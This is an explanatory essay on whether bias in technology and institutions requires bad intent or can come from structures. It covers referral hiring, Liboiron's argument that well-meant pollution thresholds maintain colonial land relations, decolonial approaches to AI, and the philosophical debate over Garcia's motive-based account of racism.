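# Whether good intentions can sustain unequal outcomes: structural and intentional accounts of bias in technology

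## What does it mean to explain bias by intention or by structure?

Software, machines and the institutions that use them often serve some groups of people worse than others. Explanations for this are either intentional or structural. An intentional explanation is that somebody disliked the group, thought less of it, or did not care what happened to it. A structural explanation is that the arrangements people work within, such as rules, records, budgets and buildings, put the group at a disadvantage, which can happen even when everybody who runs them means well. The choice matters because an employer or regulator with the wrong explanation will probably choose the wrong remedy.

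NIST (2022), the US standards agency, says in its guidance on AI that many organisations try to use people's information responsibly, but that biases in technology can still do harm "regardless of intent". Max Liboiron, a Canadian researcher on plastic pollution, goes further and argues that good intentions can help to maintain colonial relations to land. Judging a claim like that, whether about land or technology, requires a few distinctions that people often blur when they talk about bias.

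### Disparity, bias and the two accounts

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is just. For example, if a bank lends to 60% of applicants from one district and 45% from another, that is a disparity.

Statisticians use "bias" for any error that runs consistently in one direction, without moral judgment. In arguments about fairness, calling a manager, a rule or a program biased means that it leans against some group and that the lean needs a justification. The intentional and structural accounts disagree about where such a lean can be located.

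The intentional account holds that bias lies in the motives, attitudes or disregard of agents, and that institutions and tools are biased only through those agents. *Against 'institutional racism'* (Matthew, 2022) sympathetically sets out the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia's view that racism is at root ill will or disregard towards people because of their race. On this view, an institution becomes racist when that attitude gets into its goals, rules or working assumptions, as happened under apartheid. Including disregard makes the account much broader, because it then covers an official who hates nobody but is unconcerned by a result that would have alarmed him if it had fallen on his own group.

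The structural account holds that bias can lie in rules, norms, resources and material arrangements that disadvantage a group, whatever anyone intends. A structuralist can accept that bigots are common and still call an arrangement biased without first finding one. Haslanger (2022) argues in *Systemic and Structural Injustice* that people who know their way around a social system keep reproducing it, "often unknowingly and unintentionally", because its practices form the background to what they do and who they are.

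### Where the contrast comes from

The civil rights organiser Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton gave the contrast its best-known early form in *Black Power* (1967). They distinguished individual racism from institutional racism, using Birmingham, Alabama, as their example. The white terrorists who bombed a Black church there committed individual racism, which most of society deplored. Ture and Hamilton wrote that five hundred Black babies also died in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical facilities, and they called this institutional racism. It came from the ordinary working of respected institutions, it was hard to attribute to particular people, and the public condemned it far less.

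The book is only partly structural, though, because it still explains racism by motive, which it attributes to the public as well as to individual culprits. Its definition of racism requires that decisions rest on race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group", and it holds that institutional racism relies on anti-black attitudes throughout society. "Respectable" people who would never plant a bomb continue to support the officials and institutions that cause the harm.

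Some later writers did drop intention from the definition. Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor, whom Matthew quotes as a clear example, defines institutional racism by the poverty, illness and early death that policies produce, and holds that the intentions of the people involved are not what matters. The vocabulary also broadened to include "structural injustice", a general idea that Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, credits Ture and Hamilton with anticipating. The earliest use of the phrase he found is in a 1971 newspaper report on Catholic bishops who wanted their Church to count unjust institutions as a form of sin.

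### A firm that hires by referral

A hypothetical firm illustrates the difference. It has 100 staff, 90 from group A and 10 from group B, while qualified people in the area are 60% group A and 40% group B. The firm fills every vacancy through staff recommendations. All staff are equally likely to recommend someone, and they recommend friends, who belong to their own group. Managers hire whoever is recommended, regardless of group, and nobody at the firm dislikes either group.

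Of the next hundred recruits, about 90 will come from group A and 10 from group B. Recruiting in proportion to the qualified pool would bring in about 40 from group B. Because the recruits have the same mix as the existing staff, the staff stays at 90 to 10, and the next round of hiring repeats the pattern.

The referral rule copies whatever mix a firm starts with, so it does not favour group A as such. A firm that started at 60 to 40 would stay at 60 to 40. In 2015 a lawyer told SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, reasoned similarly. The lawyer said the commission thought word-of-mouth hiring could promote diversity in a diverse workforce but become a barrier in one that was not diverse.

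The assumption that friendships never cross group lines is too strict for any real workplace. Suppose instead that one referral in five goes to someone picked at random from the whole qualified pool. Group B's share of new hires then rises from 10% to 16%, which is four fifths of 10% plus one fifth of 40%. Suppose also that a tenth of each group leaves each year and the firm replaces them. If group B makes up s per cent of the staff this year, next year it makes up s + 0.1 × 0.2 × (40 − s). The pattern does fade, but the gap between s and 40 shrinks by only 2% of its size each year and takes about 34 years to halve, by which time most of the people who work there will have retired.

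An auditor who holds the intentional account would interview the managers and read their messages, looking for hostility or contempt. If she found none, she would report a disparity without bias. If she had found some, her remedies would have been aimed at people, such as discipline, training or a change of manager. She would still need to check how the staff came to be split 90 to 10, since a founder may have turned group B away on purpose, and how the managers react when they see the figures. If they would have changed the method had group A been missing out, they are showing disregard for group B, and the firm is biased even on the intentional account.

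Her structuralist colleague would say the bias lies in the recruiting channel together with the staff it draws on. Training people out of prejudice would do nothing here, because there is no prejudice to remove, but opening the channel would help. If the firm advertised half its vacancies and the advertisements drew evenly on the qualified pool, group B's share of new hires would rise to 25% in the first round, even if no one's attitudes changed.

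A federal appeals court in Chicago considered a close parallel in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Consolidated Service Systems* (Posner, 1993). The Korean immigrant who owned a small cleaning company found workers mainly by word of mouth. Over about four years, 73% of the company's applicants and 81% of its hires were Korean, in a county where Koreans made up less than 1% of the workforce and at most 3% of the cleaners. Most of the imbalance was therefore already present among the applicants, though the company also hired a larger share of its Korean applicants (33%) than of the rest (20%).

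The court agreed that chance could not explain the figures but still found no intentional discrimination. Hiring by word of mouth cost nothing, which mattered to a company with sales of $400,000 a year. Posner drew on an earlier ruling to distinguish knowing about a disparity from "an intent to cause or maintain it". The Commission had given up its separate claim about effects, so the judges ruled only on motive. Their decision shows that a large imbalance can exist without anyone proving a bad motive, but it doesn't show that the hiring method was harmless.

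### Three questions that run together

People on both sides of such a case tend to argue at once about what produced the unequal outcome, whether it is wrong, and who must answer for it.

The cause of a disparity is a matter of fact that we can't determine from the disparity alone. Matthew complains that people who speak of structural racism often mean only the racial inequality itself, and so mistake what needs explaining for its explanation. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who infers prejudice from a percentage alone. A 90-to-10 staff split could result from referrals, a hostile manager, or a shortage of qualified applicants in group B. Finding the cause requires tracing how people get hired. In the invented firm, we know the cause only because the example stipulates it.

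Showing that the outcome is wrong takes a further argument. In Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the political philosopher Jonathan Wolff separates structural harm from structural injustice. When millions of shoppers move online, their combined choices harm existing shops, but whether the shopkeepers have suffered an injustice is debatable. For Wolff, a structural injustice requires a social structure, a process that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust. One such reason is that the people harmed are already disadvantaged.

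That condition matters for the referral firm. If employers across the region have long shut group B out of good jobs, the firm adds to an existing disadvantage. If group A consists of recent immigrants with few other openings, the same percentages may not have that effect. Posner was considering the second case when he warned that forcing small immigrant businesses into costly recruitment could knock newcomers off the first rung of the ladder.

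The word "responsible" covers both blame and the duty to put things right. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim distinguish the two with the example of a spilled glass of water. Someone who pours water over your laptop in a rage deserves blame and owes you the repair, but someone who knocks the glass over through no fault of their own may owe you the repair without deserving blame. The firm's managers could likewise be blameless for the 90 to 10 split and still be obliged to change how they hire.

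Once these questions are separated, a person can give different kinds of answers to them. She can be a structuralist about causes and an intentionalist about responsibility, holding that the referral rule explains the imbalance but that no one is responsible until a manager sees the figures, understands them and decides that group B's exclusion does not matter. Estlund recounts that Pope John Paul II held roughly this position. He granted the bishops that social structures could be sinful but insisted that the real responsibility for them lay with individuals. The reverse combination is just as coherent. A founder may have excluded group B out of spite and died decades ago, and a successor who shares none of that spite may still have a duty to repair the results.

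Much of the disagreement between the two accounts comes from people answering different questions, but some of it is real. The hard part is Estlund's question, "How can something be wrong without any culprits?" If a wrong gives its victims grounds for resentment, it seems there should be someone to resent. When a hurricane wrecks a house, the owner has suffered a misfortune, and resenting the wind makes no sense. Structuralists need to explain why an unjust arrangement with no culprit differs from a misfortune like this. The problem was still open when Estlund (2025) returned to it in a seminar talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*

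### Sustaining an outcome and causing it

This report considers the claim that good intentions can sustain unequal outcomes, which is weaker than the claim that they cause them. Something sustains a disparity if the disparity continues partly because of it, however the disparity began. The invented firm may have reached its 90 to 10 split through a founder's prejudice, the make-up of the town when it opened, or luck. In each case, its referral rule sustains the split.

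Himmelreich and Lim draw the same distinction with the terms "triggering" and "maintaining" causes, and argue that reform has to target whatever maintains an injustice now. Sophia Moreau, a philosopher of law, gives an example in *Towards a Conception of Systemic Discrimination* (2026), on the Blog of the APA. Canada's child-welfare system once treated Indigenous women as unfit mothers as a matter of policy. The official policies are no longer intentionally discriminatory, but local programmes are badly underfunded and their staff understand Indigenous ways of life poorly, so they still take a disproportionate number of children from their communities. Intentional discrimination triggered this pattern, and underfunding now does much to maintain it. Moreau says persistent stereotypes also help maintain it, so attitudes still play a part.

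The claim that good intentions "sustain" unequal outcomes has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, good intentions fail to stop a disparity, as when everyone at the firm wishes group B well but the disparity remains. On the stronger reading, good intentions help the disparity persist. The staff recommend their friends because they want to help them, and these recommendations carry the 90 to 10 split into each new round of hiring. The managers, confident that nobody in the building is prejudiced, may see no reason to count employees by group. Neither reading implies that inequality usually persists this way, or that malice no longer matters.

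The weaker claim, about what sustains a disparity, is also easier to test. Researchers can change a present practice and see whether the gap closes, while finding the original cause can require reconstructing decades of decisions from poor records.

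## How does Liboiron argue that good intentions can maintain colonialism?

In *Pollution Is Colonialism*, Liboiron (2021), a Métis scientist in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, describes colonialism as a set of present-day relations to land that can be "maintained by good intentions and even good deeds". Liboiron objects to the common picture of it as something that bad people did in the past. The book's main historical example is a method that two American sanitation experts, H. W. Streeter and Earle B. Phelps, devised a century ago to protect rivers.

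### How much waste can a river take?

Bacteria in a river use up dissolved oxygen as they break down sewage and similar waste, while the river takes in new oxygen from the air. If the bacteria use oxygen much faster than the air replaces it, fish suffocate. Streeter and Phelps (1925) described the balance between these processes mathematically in *Study of pollution and natural purification of Ohio River*. According to the 1958 reprint of their report, they drew on studies that the US Public Health Service made in 1914 and 1915.

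Their formula gives the oxygen deficit, which is how far the dissolved oxygen falls below the most the water could hold. In today's notation:

D(t) = kd·L0/(kr − kd) · (e^(−kd·t) − e^(−kr·t)) + D0·e^(−kr·t)

- D(t) is the deficit, in milligrams of oxygen per litre, after the water has flowed downstream for t days.
- L0 is the waste load where the discharge enters, measured as the oxygen that bacteria will need to break all of it down.
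- kd is the daily rate at which bacteria work through the remaining waste.
- kr is the daily rate at which air makes good the deficit.
- D0 is the deficit the river already had when it reached the discharge.
- e is the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

The first part of the formula is the deficit that the new waste creates, and the second is what remains of the old one.

With a load of 20 mg/L, a kd of 0.3, a kr of 0.5 and a starting deficit of 1 mg/L, the oxygen deficit climbs to about 4.6 mg/L after one day and peaks at about 5.9 mg/L after 2.4 days. By the tenth day it has fallen to about 1.3 mg/L. Water at 20 °C can hold roughly 9 mg/L of oxygen, so only about 3 mg/L is left at the peak deficit, which is too little for many fish.

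A regulator can start with a limit on the deficit and calculate the largest load she can permit. If the limit is 4 mg/L, the largest load is about 13.3 mg/L, and the dischargers have to cut their waste by a third. If the limit is 5 mg/L, she can permit about 16.9 mg/L. The formula can't determine which limit to set, because that depends on how many fish, and how much else, people are prepared to lose. It also can't determine whether anyone may use the river for waste at all. It has no term for the people who have a claim to the river, or for whether they agreed.

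### From a safe amount to a permitted amount

Streeter and Phelps thought their principles applied to nearly every polluted stream, and the approach spread far beyond the Ohio. Liboiron calls the idea behind it the threshold theory of pollution. It holds that a river, or a human body, can take some amount of a contaminant before scientists can detect harm, and that people may therefore release that amount. Liboiron says environmental regulation in most of the world has been based on this idea since the 1930s, under names such as "critical load" and "maximum permissible dose". Earlier standards were more varied. *An Ethics of Land Relations in Science* (2021), American Scientist's review of the book, mentions smell, the colour of the water, the health of the fish and whether the river was nice to swim in.

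The theory conflates the finding that a river recovers from a certain load of pollution with permission to put that load in the river. Measurements on the Ohio can support the finding, but the permission also requires the premise that the river is there for a company or a government to use. Liboiron calls this premise assumed access to Indigenous land, and it is the core of what the book means by colonial land relations. Settlers may want the land for a farm, a mine, a research site or a place to put waste. Liboiron often capitalizes "Land" to refer to what such uses leave out, a living whole of plants, animals, water, people and histories to which people have obligations.

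Liboiron's laboratory and a campaign group on hormone-disrupting chemicals made an earlier version of the argument, about Canadian law. Discard Studies' *Pollution is Colonialism* (2017) describes a "permission-to-pollute system" in which industries may release set amounts of some effluents. These industries also report their own emissions and research whether their chemicals are harmful. According to the statement, Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent includes "consent to be polluted or not".

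Phelps matters to Liboiron's argument because his motives were good. Many of his contemporaries were ready to abandon polluted rivers to industry, but he believed science could save the rivers by keeping pollution low enough for them to recover. Liboiron calls him "a bold environmental conservationist" and says neither he nor Streeter was devoted to growth or profit. Yet Phelps did his research on Indigenous land along the Ohio without questioning his access to it, and he wanted governments to manage all rivers as places to put a controlled amount of waste.

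Liboiron compares Phelps with Lloyd Stouffer, the editor of a packaging magazine, who told the plastics industry in 1956 that its future was "in the trash can". Stouffer wanted companies to sell packages that people would use once and throw away, which works only if there is somewhere for the rubbish to go. Phelps wanted cleaner rivers, but he too assumed that the land was available. For Liboiron, that shared assumption makes both men part of colonialism, whatever each hoped to achieve.

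### Good deeds on other people's land

Most of the book's present-day examples are things that environmentalists admire. Liboiron argues that people who call for more recycling assume there will be Indigenous land for the recycling centres and the pollution they produce. In *Why pollution is as much about colonialism as chemicals*, a podcast interview from The Conversation, Liboiron says that people are still invaded even if their invaders bring in recycling.

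Liboiron's most frequent example is the beach clean-up. Volunteers who clear plastic from a beach on Indigenous land help the environment. If they go there without permission, they also decide for others what a healthy beach looks like and who may go there to clean it. "It can be environmental and colonial at the same time," Liboiron said in a radio interview published as Antidote Zine's *Entitlement and Extraction* (2021).

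Well-meant advice to foreign governments can also maintain colonialism. In 2015 the Ocean Conservancy, an American environmental charity, recommended that countries in Southeast Asia work with foreign-funded industries to build incinerators for plastic waste. Liboiron objects that wealthy countries had exported some of that waste, that outsiders then blamed local people for "mismanaging" it, and that the plan would give outsiders access to still more land. Liboiron adds that the charity was not evil, and perhaps not even aware of its assumptions.

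The most serious case is a hydroelectric dam in Liboiron's province. Supporters present such dams as a response to climate change, but the Inuit said no to this one at the start. According to Liboiron, it puts methylmercury, a toxic form of mercury, into the water and poisons food that mostly Inuit communities rely on.

The dam threatens people's health, while a beach clean-up may injure nobody. An objection based only on measured harm would therefore apply to the dam but not to the clean-up. Liboiron's objection applies to both because it is about who got to decide.

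### Where the threshold idea breaks down

Streeter and Phelps studied waste that rots. In their formula, the load shrinks every day at the rate kd, which is why the river eventually recovers. Plastic hardly rots, so its kd is close to zero. If kd is zero, the first part of the formula vanishes, so the oxygen figures look healthy however much plastic goes into the water.

Regulators could set a limit by testing for poisoning instead. These tests often assume an S-shaped curve, on which low doses do nothing measurable and harm climbs steeply after some point. Many chemicals associated with plastics are endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones. Liboiron says these cause harm at the trace quantities already present in bodies and the environment, and that they don't follow the S-shaped curves used for organic waste. If so, there may be no harmless amount for regulators to permit. No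 one can get rid of the plastic either. Cleaning it up moves it somewhere else, and Liboiron argues that recycling leads to more production.

All this is an objection to the scientific half of the threshold theory, separate from the objection about access. A government could accept the evidence on endocrine disruptors, ban them, and still assume it had the right to govern the river. Conversely, sewage does behave roughly as Streeter and Phelps described, but we cannot tell from that who agreed to have it in the river.

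### Compromise and the rules of a laboratory

Liboiron directs the Civic Laboratory for Environmental Action Research (CLEAR), a marine science laboratory at Memorial University in Newfoundland that tries to do science without assuming any entitlement to Indigenous land. Liboiron follows the scholars Eve Tuck and Wayne Yang, for whom decolonisation in North America means giving land back. Because changing a laboratory's procedures doesn't do that, Liboiron calls the lab anticolonial rather than decolonial.

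Several of the lab's rules require researchers to give up something that scientists normally want. After a large die-off of birds, a student asked to collect the bodies and look for plastic inside them. Liboiron told her she would need permission from the Indigenous group whose land it was. She protested that the birds were dead, but the answer was still no. For a year, the lab also used a standard method that dissolves shellfish so that the plastic in them floats free. Liboiron then wondered where the jars of toxic sludge it produced were going, realised that they would end up on Indigenous land, and changed the procedure. The lab no longer processes samples with toxic chemicals, which rules out a range of analyses.

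CLEAR also chooses its samples by judgement instead of at random, to focus its studies on what people in the province eat. Random samples would be better for estimating how much plastic a species contains overall. The lab accepts this limitation because the people it works for want to know about their food.

Local people also review the research and can stop it. Karl Nycklemore's review, *Max Liboiron, Pollution is Colonialism*, names two principles behind this: a community may refuse a scientific study, and it should own the results. Liboiron told The Conversation that many Indigenous nations in Canada can't hold research grants because funders don't regard their accounting as proper. Liboiron therefore holds the money, does the paperwork and leaves the decisions to the nations.

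Even with these rules, the lab is still part of the system it criticises. It belongs to a university that Liboiron calls colonial. Liboiron rejects threshold models, but has had to consider using a threshold-based measure of plastic pollution because it is one of the few measures that influence policy. Liboiron calls this situation "compromise". On this view, people who try to change a system will sometimes reproduce it because they have to work within it, and Liboiron advises them to drop the guilt and carry on.

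The idea answers the complaint that nobody can do anything right if even good deeds can be colonial. It could also become an excuse for any practice that someone would rather keep. CLEAR's handling of the sludge suggests how to tell a fair use of the idea from an excuse, since the lab changed its method once it saw the problem, even though it lost data as a result.

### Is the claim causal, or true by definition?

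Liboiron argues that colonialism consists of relations in which settlers have or assume access to Indigenous land for their own goals. People can assume that access for kind or environmental reasons, so they can take part in colonialism even with good intentions.

Liboiron says that colonialism is more than the "intent, identities, heritages, and values" of settlers and that it is about "genocide and access". If access without consent is enough to make an activity colonial, then the beach cleanup is colonial however kind the volunteers were. This conclusion follows from the definition, so no experiment could refute it. Trespass works in a similar way, since someone who walks into your garden uninvited to water the roses is still trespassing. The comparison shows that a claim can be true by definition and still be worth making, particularly to people who believe their kindness settles the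 matter.

Liboiron seems to make the stronger claim that good intentions "maintain" colonialism, meaning that well-meant acts help it last. After saying that it is colonial to plan for land in ways that serve settler goals, even well-intentioned ones, Liboiron adds, "Especially when they are well intentioned."

Liboiron and others describe a few ways good intentions could maintain colonialism. A good purpose can hide the assumption behind it. Liboiron told Antidote Zine that people celebrate a successful clean-up without acknowledging the harm it also does. A remedy can strengthen whoever already controls the land. Michelle Murphy, who helps run an Indigenous-led environmental laboratory in Toronto, argues in an interview with The Conversation that when environmentalists ask the Canadian state to regulate polluters, they affirm its authority over Indigenous land. Careful management can also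 make a practice last. Anthropology Book Forum quotes Liboiron asking when it makes sense to manage pollution instead of eliminating it, and answering that this would be colonialism.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the cases don't show how much difference good intentions made. Settlers had taken the land along the Ohio long before 1925, and they would probably have gone on using the river even if Phelps had never studied it. Compared with giving rivers up to industry altogether, which he opposed, his work promised cleaner water and left settlers' access unchanged. To show that his good intentions helped maintain that access, a historian would need a comparison, such as a river where officials had no agreed safe limit and had to negotiate with the people who claimed it.

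The dam is better evidence that the relation is real and not just a matter of words, because the builders went ahead even though the Inuit refused. But a dam built purely for profit might have gone ahead in the same way, so the case doesn't show that the builders overrode the refusal because the dam had a green purpose.

Someone who holds the intentional account of bias could reply that failing to ask whose river it is might count as disregard. Phelps would then have good intentions towards rivers but none towards the people with a prior claim to them. This reply has some force because it shows that a sincere motive can be narrow. But if everyone who accepts the common sense of their time shows disregard, the charge no longer identifies anything particular about Phelps. Most of the explanation then lies in the shared assumption, which is close to what a structuralist would say.

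A reader who rejects Liboiron's definition and reserves the word "colonialism" for conquest and foreign rule still has to accept that a safe limit on pollution doesn't amount to permission, that a project can help the environment while overriding people who have a claim to the place, and that a rule can keep having effects after everyone has forgotten its purpose. She doesn't have to accept that an uninvited clean-up belongs in the same moral category as conquest, or that it helps keep land in settlers' hands. But she does have to decide whether Indigenous peoples still have a rightful claim to the land, which the Streeter-Phelps equation can't settle. If they do, sincere intentions are no substitute for their consent.

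### Objections to a definition built on land

In the footnotes, Liboiron responds to Tiffany Lethabo King, who criticises white scholars of settler colonialism in *The Black Shoals* for putting land at the centre. King argues that genocide is settler colonialism's defining feature, and that talk of settlers' relationship to land displaces discussion of the violence done to Indigenous and Black people. Liboiron strongly agrees, but keeps the emphasis on land because land relations are central to anticolonial work as a Métis scientist, and says that "land" here is shorthand for genocide. This reply makes the mild cases harder to defend, because the connection to genocide is easy to see for a dam that poisons Inuit food but needs much more explanation for a beach clean-up.

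Colonialism has also differed from place to place. Liboiron acknowledges that decolonisation refers to knowledge in one tradition in Latin America and parts of Africa, and that a strict land-based definition will not suit every setting. Liboiron insists on that definition because many academics in North America say they are decolonising a syllabus or a panel when no land has been returned.

Plastics researchers have also raised a practical objection. Scientists usually distinguish contamination, where a substance is present, from pollution, where someone has shown that it does harm. Chelsea Rochman and colleagues warned that blurring the two could let the plastics industry delay action by pointing out that nobody had demonstrated harm. Liboiron partly agrees, and proposes that people who think of pollution as a bad relation should say so openly instead of presenting it as a scientific finding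 of harm. This is sound advice, but it means winning a moral argument as well as a scientific one, and regulators are more used to scientific arguments.

### Colonial analysis of AI

Liboiron makes this argument about land and pollution, and warns that ideas from Newfoundland and Labrador will not always make sense elsewhere. Other writers had begun to apply theories of colonialism to AI before Liboiron's book came out.

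Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, comes closest to Liboiron on intentions. An algorithm might stop an employer from rejecting someone because of their ethnicity, but Zajko thinks such rejections are a minor part of what sustains the large inequalities between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people in Canada. He sees their common cause as settler colonialism, which he describes as a social structure organised around dispossession, the elimination of Indigenous peoples and control over land. Treating everyone identically as Canadian citizens would not undo this structure and could amount to assimilation. He concludes that racism and sexism persist through "the daily 'unintentional' actions of well-meaning people". His paper is theoretical and does not measure how much of the inequality each cause explains.

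In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), then at DeepMind and Oxford, use the broader idea of "coloniality", the patterns of power that survive after colonial rule has ended. They distinguish returning territory from undoing colonial ways of organising power, economics and knowledge, and focus on the latter. They also describe digital spaces as territories that, like physical ones, are prone to extraction.

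Some of the examples that Mohamed and colleagues give don't involve good intentions. Cambridge Analytica, a British political data firm, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, and deliberately chose those countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. Data labelling is a more mixed case. Companies pay people very little to label the data used to train AI systems, and many of these workers live in former colonies, but Mohamed and colleagues grant that the work also brings economic development and flexibility. Their closest example to Liboiron's beach clean-ups is "AI for Good" projects, which aim to help poorer countries. They trace the failure of many development projects partly to paternalism, and they ask technologists to move from benevolence towards solidarity, for example by designing systems together with the communities those systems will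 affect.

Liboiron's question about access applies directly, without an analogy, if a company builds a data centre on land that an Indigenous nation claims, or draws on its water. The analogy also works fairly well when researchers collect a community's data because it is available and nobody seems to be using it, which is how the student at CLEAR thought about the dead birds.

Liboiron's argument works less well for data in general. Copying a photograph leaves the original in place, so it doesn't exclude others the way taking land does. The person in the photograph may lose privacy or a share of the profits, but that is a different kind of loss. Consent is also harder to arrange, because a dataset scraped from the web may involve millions of strangers who lack the common representatives that a nation with a claim to a river has.

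The two approaches also disagree about what "colonialism" covers. Liboiron, again following Tuck and Yang, warns against using the word for every kind of exclusion or bad behaviour. Mohamed and colleagues include facial recognition that fails to detect Black faces and recruitment software that discriminates against women, neither of which is about Indigenous land. They can defend this by pointing to the Latin American tradition that Liboiron recognises, since they rely on one of its leading figures, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. They admit that their framework can reduce people's lives to crude oppositions such as "the West and the rest". A wider definition is also less useful for identifying a particular cause or remedy.

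One example from Mohamed and colleagues would count as colonial on either definition. They write that when the New Zealand government introduced predictive algorithms for child welfare, it initially targeted Māori, who have long experienced institutional racism. Engineers can measure such a tool's error rate and reduce it to a tolerable level, much as discrimination law sometimes sets a threshold for unequal outcomes. This resembles working out how much sewage the Ohio River can take. A lower error rate would spare some families a wrongful intervention, but it wouldn't settle whether the state should be scoring Māori families at all, or whether they could refuse.

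## Does bias require a bad motive, and does an unequal outcome prove it?

On Liboiron's account, Phelps took part in colonialism even though he meant well. Philosophers of race disagree about whether the same can be true of racism, and much of their argument is in response to J. L. A. Garcia's article "The Heart of Racism" (1996). Garcia holds that there is no racism without a bad attitude somewhere. Some writers on the other side hold that an unequal outcome is enough. It is possible to reject both claims.

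### Garcia's case for motives

For Garcia, that attitude is ill will or disregard towards people because of their race. Someone who shows disregard may wish nobody harm but "objectionably fails to take care not to injure them" (quoted from the article in MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Racism in the Heart*, 2014). On Garcia's account, an institution that leaves one race worse off is racist only if such an attitude has infected it.

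Garcia (2018) defends this view in *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis*, arguing that we should judge actions as expressions of somebody's mind. He imagines an act of racist violence so outrageous that the backlash reduces racial disadvantage. He also imagines an anti-racist programme that provokes so much opposition that the victims of racism end up worse off. Garcia thinks a charge as serious as discrimination shouldn't depend on luck in this way, because if results decided it, the programme would be discriminatory and the attack would not.

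For Garcia, a racist may oppose a group's welfare, but may also be indifferent to it, care too little about it, care without ever acting, or care in a condescending way. People can bring any of these attitudes to an institution when they design it, run it or merely keep it going. One of his examples is a city that raises its public transport fares, which hurts Black residents most because they are disproportionately poor and reliant on public transport. If the councillors know this but keep the increase because they don't much care what happens to Black people, their decision is racist. If councillors elsewhere made the same increase after an honest search for alternatives, Garcia would have to judge them differently, even though their passengers would pay just as much.

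Garcia also considers well-meaning people who serve racist institutions. Their actions can be racist in an extended sense if they obey people who are acting from ill will, but they deserve less blame. *What Does It Mean to Say "The Criminal Justice System Is Racist"?* (Wirts, 2023) gives an example that fits, adapted from a real court case. In a county where half the postal workers but only 18% of the residents are Black, the chief prosecutor tells his staff to keep postal workers off juries. He claims that the job turns people into rule-breakers, hiding his real aim of having fewer Black jurors. His staff apply the policy to postal workers of every race, and nobody notices its effect on the juries.

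According to Garcia, institutional racism can continue after everyone who wanted to hurt the group has died, because officials may go on applying a rule they don't understand. The intentional account is therefore compatible with good intentions sustaining unequal outcomes. Garcia insists only on a bad motive somewhere, either in the rule's history or among the people who keep it.

This leads Garcia to the odd result that a procedure can still be racist after it stops hurting the targeted group in particular. In his hypothetical case, one race designed the procedure to harm another, and later generations keep it out of respect for custom, though the hostility has faded and the races are now equal. Wirts replies that a policy stops being racist when it stops doing harm, though she counts insults as harm. Clauses in old American deeds that forbid selling a house to non-white buyers have no legal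 force today, but she still considers them racist because they are insulting.

### Racism without ill will

In *Is Racism in the "Heart"?* (2002), the philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that it is hard to identify racist attitudes without appealing to beliefs, because hating someone for being Black seems to require some idea of what Black people are like. He also objects that Garcia's view hides how people can be complicit in racial oppression without hating anyone. Shelby treats racism as an ideology, a set of widely shared misleading beliefs and implicit attitudes about race that help keep an unjust order in place.

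Garcia and Shelby disagree about people who sincerely believe something false. A teacher might learn from every book and colleague that Black pupils do badly at mathematics, regret it, and gently steer them towards other subjects. Garcia can count her condescension as racist if she looks down on them. Otherwise he would call her prejudiced but not racist, because he thinks a belief about race is racist only when it comes from ill feeling. Shelby holds that the ideology works through people like her, and that the pupils miss the same lessons whatever she feels about them.

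Mills (2003), in *"Heart" Attack*, also denies that racism requires ill will. He argues that Garcia claims to capture the everyday meaning of "racism" but changes it, and that defining racism as always a moral failing misdescribes both what it covers and how it works. Mills offers no definition of his own, but he thinks traditional left-wing structural analyses do better.

Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, builds on Shelby but argues that shared beliefs are too narrow an explanation. She points out that people's justifications for a practice can change while their behaviour stays much the same. On her account, racism is a web of practices, attitudes, meanings and material conditions that sustain one another. When good schools go up in white suburbs and toxic waste goes to poor Black neighbourhoods, people see this, form a view of what each group deserves, and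 make the next decision accordingly. Attitudes are part of this loop but don't explain it alone, just as a thermostat's setting doesn't explain a room's steady temperature without the heating.

An unfair result doesn't require malice, as Haslanger's example of swimming pools shows. A city has money for six public pools and spaces them evenly across the map, which looks fair. But its poor residents live in crowded housing projects in the southeast, and many households in the north have their own pools. Even spacing therefore puts public pools where many people already have private ones and too few in the southeast, where people need them. The same rule could be fair in a city with different housing.

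In earlier work, Haslanger called the link between race and harm a "nonaccidental correlation". Garcia argues from this phrase that an accident is a result the agent neither intended nor foresaw, so a nonaccidental harm must be one the agent intended or foresaw. He adds that going ahead with a harm you foresee shows disregard. But "accidental" can also mean coincidental. The shortage of pools in the southeast is not a coincidence, because any planner who followed that rule in that city would produce it. Garcia is still partly right about real planners, who could have foreseen the shortage by looking at a map.

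Wirts mainly objects that Garcia can't explain patterns of discrimination. She cites research showing that American police are more likely to stop Black drivers than white drivers by day but not at night, when it is harder to see a driver's race. That looks like direct discrimination, and Garcia can explain why the officers deserve blame for it, but not why so many of them are biased against the same group. Wirts describes a loop in which the stereotype of the Black criminal leads to more arrests and prison sentences for Black people, and those figures then seem to confirm the stereotype. She acknowledges that Garcia may never have set out to explain such patterns.

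### Matthew's objections to judging by outcome

If a motive isn't necessary, it is tempting to judge institutions by their outcomes alone. Matthew argues against doing so, and starts from four imaginary institutions or groups of institutions:

- An institution has rules that deliberately disadvantage one race, and its staff apply them as written.
- An institution has rules that don't mention race, but some of its staff discriminate.
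- Several connected institutions have rules that don't mention race, and their staff apply them without regard to race, but the rules disadvantage a historically oppressed group.
- A single institution has neutral rules and race-blind staff, with the same effect.

Nearly everyone would call openly racial rules institutional racism. Biased staff are a less clear case, because it is hard to say how many there must be before the institution itself is biased. The main dispute is about neutral rules applied by race-blind staff, which Matthew describes using Shelby's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic racism. An institution is intrinsically racist because of its own features, such as its goals, the content of its rules or the way staff apply them. It is extrinsically racist if one of its neutral policies falls more heavily on an unfairly disadvantaged racial group. Matthew accepts that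 intrinsic racism exists but argues that the extrinsic kind isn't racism.

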